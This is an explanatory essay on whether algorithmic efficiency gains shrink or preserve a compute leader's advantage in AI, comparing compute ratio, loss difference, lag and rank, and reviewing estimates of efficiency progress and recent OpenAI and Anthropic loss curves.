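# Whether Algorithmic Efficiency Gains Shrink or Preserve a Compute Leader's Advantage

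## Compute, algorithmic efficiency and their two effects

Companies train large AI models on clusters of specialised chips, and a company with more chips can usually train a better model. Researchers also keep finding training methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. A better method lets a company with few chips achieve results that it could not before, but it also helps a company with many chips, which can run the same method on all of its hardware. It is therefore not obvious whether better methods narrow the gap between the leader (the developer with the most computing power) and a follower (a developer with less), or leave it unchanged. The question matters to governments that want to control dangerous AI by controlling chips, and to anyone estimating how long a lead in AI will last.

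### Training compute and scaling laws

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. A language model's training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model learns from. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. It covers a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Recent models can take over a hundred times as much, though perhaps less than outsiders had assumed. Most of the Claude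 models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a model learns to predict text. Developers judge the result by pretraining loss, the model's average error on text it has not seen, where lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many other techniques developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that loss is therefore the measure to track.

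Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses this omission, which can be large. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's composite capability index and GPT-4o scored 127.

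Still, loss is the measure for which researchers have the best formula. Scaling laws are curves fitted to many training runs of different sizes, and the usual form is

L = A·C^(-α) + L0

Here L0 is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can lower because even a perfect predictor could not always guess the next word. The other term is a power law, so multiplying C by a given factor always shrinks that term by the same proportion. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7.

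The exponent and the floor come from the Chinchilla experiments. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the fit, which has one term for parameters that falls as N^(-0.339) and one for data that falls as D^(-0.285). If a developer always splits its compute optimally between N and D, the two exponents combine into 0.339 × 0.285 / (0.339 + 0.285), or 0.155. The split matters a good deal. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, after training on four times more text with the same amount of compute.

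With these constants, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. A run of 10^26 FLOP reaches a loss of 1.80 and a run of 10^27 reaches 1.77. The constants come from much smaller models, so the third digit is unreliable at this scale, and a re-analysis that Pearce and Song also use gives an exponent nearer 0.178 and a floor of about 1.8. The general pattern is more dependable than the exact values. More compute keeps reducing the loss, but each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is because predicting human text takes a limited set of abilities, and as models grow they pick up ever narrower and less common ones.

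### What an efficiency gain is

A scaling law of this kind describes one training method. A better method gets a lower loss from the same training compute C. A method's algorithmic efficiency is how much capability it gets from a given amount of training compute.

One example is Muon, a recent optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that turns the errors on each batch of text into adjustments to the parameters. AdamW, the long-standing default, sets the step size for each parameter separately. Muon treats each weight matrix (a table of parameters inside one of the model's layers) as a whole, and reshapes the proposed adjustment to be about equally strong in every direction, so that a few directions don't dominate. In the experiments in *Muon* (2025), the optimizer reached any given loss with 48–52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed.

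Other tests found smaller gains. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon saves 10–15% of the tokens, and therefore 10–15% of the compute for a model of fixed size. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every main comparison at equal data, but AdamW did better on language models at equal running time, because the reference version of Muon spent over half of that time on its own extra arithmetic. Even for one well-studied technique, the size of the gain depends on how it is measured.

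The usual way to put a number on a gain is to ask how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new result. The factor by which compute would have had to rise is the compute-equivalent gain. If Muon really halves the FLOP, its gain is 2. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows with invented figures how a company might do this for a whole year of improvements at once:

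- In 2025 it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 a better one with 3 × 10^25.
- From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it works out that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model.
- The gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, a little over 3.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The second run in Davidson's example used 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured in 2025 terms. The scaling law keeps the same form when effective compute replaces C.

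Algorithmic efficiency gains seem to have mattered more lately than larger training runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained the modest size of Anthropic's runs by saying that algorithmic progress had come to dominate the growth in capability. He reportedly added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

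### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what efficiency gains do to developers of different sizes; the AAAI conference published it in 2025. It starts from money. An investment of i dollars buys b operations at the current price of hardware, b = f_h(i). A training method turns those operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Put together,

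p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as loss, rather than the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance rises with investment, and both cheaper chips and better algorithms shift the curve relating the two.

When the curve moves to the left, a given level of performance takes less money to reach. This is the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The new curve is also higher at any given budget, so the same money buys a better model. This is the performance effect. Leaders and followers both get both effects, because the two are the same shift measured sideways or upwards.

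Both terms come from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who asked the same question about data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They examined the intuition that methods needing less data would erode the position of data-rich firms, and found it only partly correct. Suppose that performance always rises with the amount of data, p = f(d), and that a better method makes d examples work like some larger number g(d). If all firms have the method, they all perform better than before, and the firm with the most data still comes first.

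How far ahead the leader stays depends on g. Tucker and colleagues distinguish methods that multiply everyone's data by a constant from methods that add a fixed amount to it, such as reusing what a system learned on a different task. The same distinction applies to compute. Multiplying two developers' compute by the same constant preserves the ratio between them, while adding the same amount to both shrinks it. For example, if a developer with 10^27 FLOP and one with 10^26 each gain an extra 10^27, the ratio falls from 10 to 1.8. A published model that anyone can build on works a little like a fixed addition, because everyone who starts from it skips the same stretch of training. Estimates of algorithmic progress normally take the form of a multiplier.

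Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions to show how a new capability reaches large investors, then smaller companies, then individuals. They assume that every developer's investment stays constant, that all developers have equal access to efficiency improvements, and that each can use only the models it has trained itself. They relax all three assumptions later in the paper.

Investment has not been constant, especially among leading developers. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. When leaders raise their spending faster than others do, the gap widens regardless of algorithmic progress.

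The assumption of equal access also fails, and unequal access can favor either side. With a compute ratio of 10, a threefold efficiency gain raises the effective ratio to 30 if only the leader has it and lowers it to about 3.3 if only the follower does. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. By contrast, Muon's workings are public, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both adopted it for large models, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

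The third assumption failed in July 2023, when Meta released the parameters of Llama 2. Anyone who downloaded them got the model's capabilities without paying for a training run, which immediately narrowed the gap. Whether efficiency gains shrink or preserve a lead depends largely on which of the three assumptions fail, and by how much.

### A Leader and a Follower

It helps to see first what happens when all of them hold. Imagine two developers. The Leader trains with 10^27 FLOP and the Follower with 10^26, about the upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. Neither adds any physical compute. Both get the same algorithmic improvements at the same moment, and these triple efficiency every year. (Three is a convenient number, not an estimate of the current rate.)

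After one year, the Leader has an effective compute of 3 × 10^27 and the Follower 3 × 10^26. After two years, they have 9 × 10^27 and 9 × 10^26. The common factor cancels, so the ratio stays at 10.

Meanwhile the Follower is passing levels that only the Leader used to reach. It matches the Leader's starting level once its own efficiency has risen tenfold, and at threefold a year that takes

t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

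By then the Leader's effective compute is 10^28. The Follower reaches that level 2.1 years later, when the Leader is again ten times ahead. The lag, meaning the time since the Leader first reached the Follower's present level, stays at 2.1 years as long as efficiency keeps improving at this rate. If efficiency rose tenfold a year instead, the lag would shrink to one year, but the ratio would still be 10.

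The constant ratio requires a condition beyond the paper's three. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the Leader stays in first place as long as the curve rises everywhere. For the ratio to stay at exactly 10, each improvement must also provide the same multiplier at 10^26 FLOP as at 10^27, but Davidson points out that many techniques help more in larger runs.

### Two opposite conclusions

Some people conclude from similar arithmetic that compute leads fade. Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, whose training budget stays at $1,000, with one that starts from the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. By the paper's figures, the difference in loss between them grows for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, even though the richer developer's compute lead keeps growing exponentially. The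 researchers conclude that companies able to scale much faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage in capabilities.

Heim and Pilz reach the opposite conclusion, that leads persist, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. They accept that falling costs spread each capability to more groups, but argue that lower costs also let large investors develop new capabilities sooner. Those investors may advance the frontier faster than groups with fewer resources can catch up. Governments should therefore expect capabilities to spread widely and a few companies to encounter each new danger first.

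These conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different quantities. Under the scaling law above, the Leader's and the Follower's losses start 0.030 apart. The difference falls to 0.025 after a year of shared progress and 0.018 after three years, because both developers are approaching the same floor. The compute ratio and the lag stay constant over those three years. The case for fading leads is therefore sound if a small difference in loss means a small difference in what the models can do, but that is its weak step. Gundlach and colleagues support this step with benchmark data, but they are unsure whether it holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on data the models generate themselves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which generalizes their argument, acknowledges that there is no obvious way to translate loss into usefulness.

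The same disagreement arose over Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took it as very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, since developers too small to monitor might soon train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure covered only most of the models, and the strongest might well have used more. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. In that case, a developer starting now would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match its successor, Fable 5.2.

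## Choosing which gap to measure

People who agree on every fact about the Leader and the Follower can still disagree about whether the lead is shrinking, because they can measure it in different ways. Four measures matter here: the compute ratio, the difference in loss, the lag, and rank, meaning who comes out ahead when the two compete. The table follows these two invented developers through one year. Both use the same methods throughout, and those methods had been improving threefold annually before that year began.

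| | At the start | After a year of threefold progress | After a year of tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference in loss | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Lag | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| Rank | Leader first | Leader first | Leader first |

### The compute ratio

The ratio suits questions about which developer will reach a new capability first. If the capability appears at a level of effective compute that nobody has reached yet, the developer with more chips gets there first, and efficiency gains that multiply everyone's effective compute equally don't change that order. Export controls on chips also act most directly on the ratio.

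Its weakness is that the same ratio can correspond to very different gaps in performance. Under the scaling law given earlier, runs of 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP differ in loss by 0.26. The Leader and the Follower also have a ratio of 10, but each has a million times more compute, and their losses differ by only 0.030.

### The difference in loss

Only the reducible part of the loss, 1070·C^(-0.155), differs between the two developers. It is 0.0699 for the Leader and 0.0999 for the Follower, a ratio of 1.43. After a shared threefold gain, the figures are 0.0589 and 0.0842. The difference falls from 0.030 to 0.025, but the ratio is still 1.43.

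Both results follow from the power law. Tripling effective compute multiplies reducible loss by 3^(-0.155), or 0.84, whatever its starting value. Each developer's reducible loss therefore falls by 16%, and so does the difference between them. At this rate, the difference halves about every four years. With a smaller exponent, it still shrinks, but more slowly. Pearce and Song also report an older study's estimate of 0.057, with which a threefold gain would remove only 6% of the difference.

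Gundlach and colleagues offer one way to judge whether a loss difference of 0.025 is small. They ask how many tokens of text an ideal observer, who can see the probability that each model gave to every token, would need to decide which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The expected number is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For the Leader and the Follower, that is 88 tokens at the start and 105 a year later, which is still only a short paragraph. The models are slowly becoming harder to tell apart, though the observer would need fewer tokens if the text were specialised.

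Loss has practical advantages as a measure. Pachocki proposes using it to compare developers and set shared safety standards, and Kaplan notes that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also stayed informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It is the natural measure for comparing how well two models predict text on average.

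Comparing two companies' losses is harder than comparing two points on one curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that scores vary with the test data, the training regime and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict. At the Leader's level, this would raise the loss per token by about 0.09, three times the gap between the pair. Developers would have to measure loss per character on a common text to remove this particular problem.

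The larger difficulty is that models with equal loss can differ greatly in capability, as GPT-4o and o1 do, so a follower could match a leader's loss and still be years behind. The later o3 also had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, according to Lorica, but its capability score was 22 points higher. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 barely improved on the pretraining loss of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

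The same loss figures can also produce a widening gap in the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of human work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* relates this length to the error rate. If a task consists of many independent steps, each with a small probability ε of going wrong, a model completes tasks of about 0.69/ε steps half the time. If ε falls in proportion to reducible loss and the Follower's models can manage seven-hour tasks, the Leader's can manage ten-hour tasks. A shared threefold gain raises these to 8.3 and 11.9 hours, so the gap grows from 3.0 hours to 3.6. Real tasks aren't chains of independent steps, but the example shows that the choice of unit can determine whether the gap widens or narrows. On scores with an upper limit, such as percentages on a test,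 the gap eventually narrows, much as it does for loss.

### The lag

The Follower's lag, T, is the time that shared progress takes to multiply effective compute by the compute ratio. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the earlier calculation for the pair becomes a general formula:

T = ln(C_L / C_F) / ln g

Here C_L and C_F are the Leader's and the Follower's compute. If both developers also add chips at the same rate, g has to include that growth.

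When progress speeds up from threefold to tenfold a year, the lag takes a year to fall from 2.1 years to 1.0. During that year, the Follower is quickly passing levels that the Leader reached in the slower period. After six months, the lag is about 1.5 years. Anyone watching the two developers' releases would see the Follower catching up month after month, even though it would still be exactly ten times behind in effective compute.

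The lag can shorten without the lead shrinking, because more progress now happens each month. Efficiency rises by about 10% a month at the slower rate and 21% at the faster one, so a tenfold improvement that used to take 25 months now takes 12.

There is good evidence that models now improve more per month than they used to. In Cotra and Denain's fit, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. A seven-week lag on the new trend therefore produces about the same gap in loss as a one-year lag on the old one, though the new trend covers less than a year of models.

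Other measures sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes a change close to the invented one, but in task length rather than effective compute. Task lengths grew about 3.3-fold a year on METR's original trend and about tenfold a year among models released in 2024 and 2025. On the faster trend, a model six months behind the frontier handles tasks about a third as long as the frontier model does, a gap that corresponded to a year's lag on the old trend.

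A shorter lag can still do harm, because some preparations take a fixed amount of calendar time. For those, the lag is the right measure. Pilz and colleagues argue that the protection society can build against a dangerous capability depends on how long the capability takes to spread from its discoverer to malicious or careless groups. Hospitals that need eighteen months to replace vulnerable software have enough time if the lag is 2.1 years, but not if it is one year. The shorter lag leaves them worse off even though the Leader is as far ahead in compute as before. Only preparations that AI itself speeds up could avoid this harm.

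### Rank and positional competition

In positional competition, the reward depends on outperforming a rival, not on absolute performance. Pilz and colleagues give trading, lawsuits and competition for a fixed pool of audience attention as examples. In the extreme case, the winner takes everything, as when a government awards a contract to the highest-scoring model. A shared efficiency gain may then nearly eliminate the performance gap without changing who gets the contract.

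Financial markets provide a well-measured case, although the firms compete on communication speed rather than training compute. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) studies two securities that track the S&P 500 share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one jumps, the other follows a moment later, and a trader who acts in between can make a nearly certain profit. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so only the trader whose message arrives first gets that profit.

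Every serious competitor invested in speed. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon made it obsolete. Between 2005 and 2011, faster technology cut the median duration of an opportunity from 97 milliseconds to 7. Traders had to be faster to win, but the median profit on each opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded.

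Small advantages can add up to large sums. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that the average race was worth only about half a tick, a tick being the smallest possible price change, but they estimated that the races were worth around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

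How much an edge is worth also depends on the rules. Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with an auction once a second. In their model, a one-millisecond advantage would then be worth a thousandth as much, and traders with the same news would have to compete on price. Similarly, a small lead in AI would take the whole prize only if the contest rewarded no one but the first or the best.

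Most contests also involve some luck, so the better side has only a better chance. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a rule that turns each side's effort into a probability of winning; *Success functions in large contests* (2024) traces the idea to Tullock and to Lazear and Rosen. The form of the rule decides what a shared gain does. In the simplest ratio form, with effective compute standing in for effort, the Leader's chance is

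C_L / (C_L + C_F) = 10/11, or 91%

Tripling both amounts leaves the Leader's chance of winning at 91%. In a difference form, only the gap between the two sides matters. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) credits Hirshleifer with studying this form first. If the Leader again starts at 91% but its odds of winning depend exponentially on the difference in loss, shared threefold progress lowers its chance to 87% after one year and 80% after three.

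Evidence from one game, Hex, favors the ratio form. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex and played saved versions of them against one another. A model with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones compares this to a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, which is exactly the ratio form.

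Jones's results are in Elo, the rating system used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. Ten times the compute added about 500 points, enough to win roughly 95% of games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) explains that Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, so multiplying both players' strengths by the same constant doesn't change the predicted result. If a threefold efficiency gain worked like threefold compute, it would add about 240 points to each side and leave the odds unchanged, at least until play became nearly perfect. But Hex has very simple rules, and Jones did not know whether other games would behave the same way.

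Attackers and defenders are in positional competition too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a developer that stays ahead could use its models to find flaws in software before attackers with weaker models exploit them. If that works, rank matters more to the defenders than the attackers' absolute capability. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an opponent looks for the situations its rival handles worst, so the average difference in loss may be a poor guide to such a contest.

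Being ahead does not guarantee a successful defence. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that attack and defence may depend on different skills, so one model may be better at finding flaws and another at repairing them. Defence may be even harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The Leader could then keep its rank and its tenfold compute ratio and still be unable to protect anyone. The lag would matter more, because it is the time available for restricting access or preparing other protection before the Follower gains the same capability.

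## Estimating how fast efficiency improves

How long the Follower needs to reach the Leader's present level depends on how much efficiency improves each year. The threefold annual gain used so far is a made-up figure. Published estimates range from less than twofold to nearly sixtyfold a year. They differ partly because they cover different models and periods, but much of the spread arises because some measure how fast the compute needed to match an old result falls, while others measure how fast the best models improve.

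### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an existing capability. To measure it, a researcher picks a test score and finds the smallest training run that had reached it by each date. If the smallest run used 10^25 FLOP at one date and 10^24 a year later, catch-up progress was tenfold over that year.

Frontier progress is the compute-equivalent gain that better algorithms bring to the best models, at the amount of compute the leader actually uses.

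For the invented pair, the two rates are equal because every improvement multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. In reality, catch-up progress is probably faster. A follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's finished model (distillation), and it already knows that the result is achievable. The first model to reach a score may also have used far more compute than it needed. When a later developer avoids that waste, measured catch-up is rapid even though nobody has learned how to build a better frontier model. The rates can also differ because, as Davidson points out, some techniques help more in large training runs than in small ones.

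The leader also benefits from catch-up progress. It can replace last year's model with a cheaper one of the same quality, but this doesn't advance frontier capabilities.

### Compute needed for a fixed result

The best-known early estimate is for image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer published networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. This estimate covers only catch-up progress, since the best classifiers of 2019 were far more accurate than AlexNet.

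*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 published results on standard texts, because retraining every system was not possible. It fits a scaling law in which the value of each unit of compute grows steadily with the calendar year. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The uncertainty is large, with the estimated time for the required compute to halve ranging from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction a year.

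The fitted equation has the same yearly gain at every scale, so it cannot show whether small developers gained more than large ones. The fit also relies on whatever results developers published. If developers gave their largest budgets to their most promising methods, the fit attributes some of those methods' contribution to compute and underestimates efficiency gains.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Reaching AlexNet-level accuracy takes almost no compute today, and the language data end before developers began training models to reason at length. But the threefold figure that many people still quote comes from work of this kind, which covers only pretraining.

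### Estimates based on capability scores

Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, wanted to include the rest of training, so *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses scores on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis instead of loss. Scher grouped the models by score level, found the models at each level that had set a new record for low training compute, and measured how quickly those records fell.

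The weighted average of these slopes is 57-fold a year and the median is 16-fold. The gap between the two suggests the data may be unreliable, and individual results ranged from about 1.2-fold a year to more than 19,000-fold. Scher's overall estimate was a more cautious 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

One critic argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make them easy to catch. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic accepted having been wrong about the two models. But the critic's wider point still holds, because catching up with a wasteful leader differs from catching up with an efficient one, and a single average doesn't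 describe either case very well.

Other objections concern what the scores measure:

- Newer developers may tune their models to the popular tests, so that a small model matches an older one's score without matching its general ability.
- Test questions spread across the internet and end up in training data. This is known as contamination, and it favors whichever model came later.
- Newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training. They reach a score with less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer.

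In reply to the last objection, Scher argued that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, just as the invention of the transformer was (the network design behind today's language models). That seems right for estimating what a follower can build. It is less convincing for estimating the total compute a capability requires, because the follower also needs compute to generate the long answers. Missing data biases the estimates in the other direction. Companies rarely disclose the compute behind their proprietary models, so the records leave out some of the most efficient ones.

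The two sides disagreed less than their argument suggests. The critic also thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress, and predicted that the compute needed to reach one particular benchmark score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. Scher thought that quite likely. Allowing for tuning and contamination, a reasonable central guess is that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls about tenfold a year, though this could be off by more than a factor of two.

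For the Follower, which has a tenth of the Leader's compute, the choice of rate makes a large difference:

| Catch-up progress per year | Time for the Follower to reach the Leader's starting level |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 57-fold | 7 months |
| 200-fold | 5 months |

Scher's 80% range covers the whole table, so a government planning defences against a capability the Leader has just reached might have anywhere from less than half a year to more than three years.

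### How much of the gain comes from data

Whether a follower can obtain a gain depends partly on what produced it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated gains due to the training recipe (the network's design, the optimizer and similar choices) from gains due to the training text. They took a public recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, with budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP.

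Patel and Han compared models on benchmarks rather than loss, because a model's loss depends on which text it learned from. They used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Using benchmarks made the results noisier, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

At 10^19 FLOP, the better data improved performance as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the better recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, with separate, additive effects of data and recipe explaining 88% of the variation in scores. A developer could therefore adopt the new data without the new recipe and still get most of the benefit. If the gains multiply, the total over six years is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

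The data changed a lot. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections draw on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers use trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

If better data account for a large share of efficiency gains, followers benefit as long as the data are public. A small developer can download a 2025 dataset and, at this scale, get the benefit of twelve times as many chips without doing any of the research. The leader can download it too, so the compute ratio doesn't change, but even groups with no talent for designing networks can then reach existing capabilities with less compute.

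The leader may also gain less from the same collection. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can learn from the good parts of a collection even when it contains a lot of poor text. Strict filtering can hurt a large model, because so little text remains that training has to repeat it many times. If Patel and Han are right, better public data contribute more to catch-up progress than to frontier progress.

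They also warn against reading the 3.7-fold figure as the full value of work on models. Much of that work made very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits. This benefit hardly shows up in a test at 10^19 FLOP, and it goes mainly to whoever has the most chips.

The 12-to-3.7 split may not apply to the Follower's training run, which is ten million times larger than the largest in the study. The study also covers only public material, while leading companies also train on text they have licensed, collected from users or generated with their own models. If most of today's data gains come from those sources, a large share of gains from data would protect the leader instead. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they do not know how far it can replace new human text.

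### The OpenAI and Anthropic loss curves

The loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 are a different kind of evidence because they are a leading company's internal measurements of its own models. They cover 13 base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet undergone reinforcement learning, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the figure, called log-perplexity. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the sample.

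The table combines values from Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The last column converts each loss back into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | about 0.90 | 41% |
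| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 42% |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% |

The METR slopes given earlier, a fall of 0.022 a year and then 0.156, come from fitting two straight lines to these data, with a bend in February 2026. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so that model does not account for the steeper slope. The headline figure of a sevenfold speed-up is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

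A sevenfold jump in the rate of algorithmic progress is only one possible explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after two years in which it failed to scale up its pretraining but its researchers kept finding improvements. In about March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. Solving its pretraining problems would also have let OpenAI use chips that it couldn't use before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another very large run, since outsiders usually estimate that such runs take three to four months.

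This explanation fits the timing well and doesn't require research to have become faster. If two years of improvements arrived within a few months, the steep part of the curve overstates the yearly rate and the flat part understates it. Averaging METR's two slopes over the four years to November 2026 gives a fall of a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and a third of the new one.

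Cornelißen reports that Pachocki expects further field-changing capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, but in more than a year at the four-year average.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the figures may not correct for a new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts text into fewer pieces, it could have hidden real progress after GPT-4 and made the early part of the curve look too flat, but it could not explain a fall that began two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. The post's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

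Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, is a partial check and covers models from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal ones. Anthropic measures loss on different data from OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That supports gw's view that the sharp bend was peculiar to OpenAI. It also suggests that steady progress in pretraining was possible throughout. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP, better methods must have accounted for much of Anthropic's progress that year.

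### From loss to an efficiency rate

Even a perfectly measured loss curve does not give the yearly efficiency gain. Turning a fall in loss into a factor of effective compute requires the irreducible loss, L0, and for OpenAI's code nobody knows it. Under the scaling law introduced earlier, a fall from L1 to L2 takes an increase in effective compute of

((L1 − L0) / (L2 − L0))^(1/α)

At the new rate, a loss of 0.90 falls to 0.744 in a year. The exponent for OpenAI's code is not public, so this estimate uses the one for ordinary text, α = 0.155. That year of progress would need 3.4 times the effective compute if L0 were zero and 24 times if L0 were 0.5. The same curve is therefore compatible with a rate close to the invented one and with a rate eight times as high.

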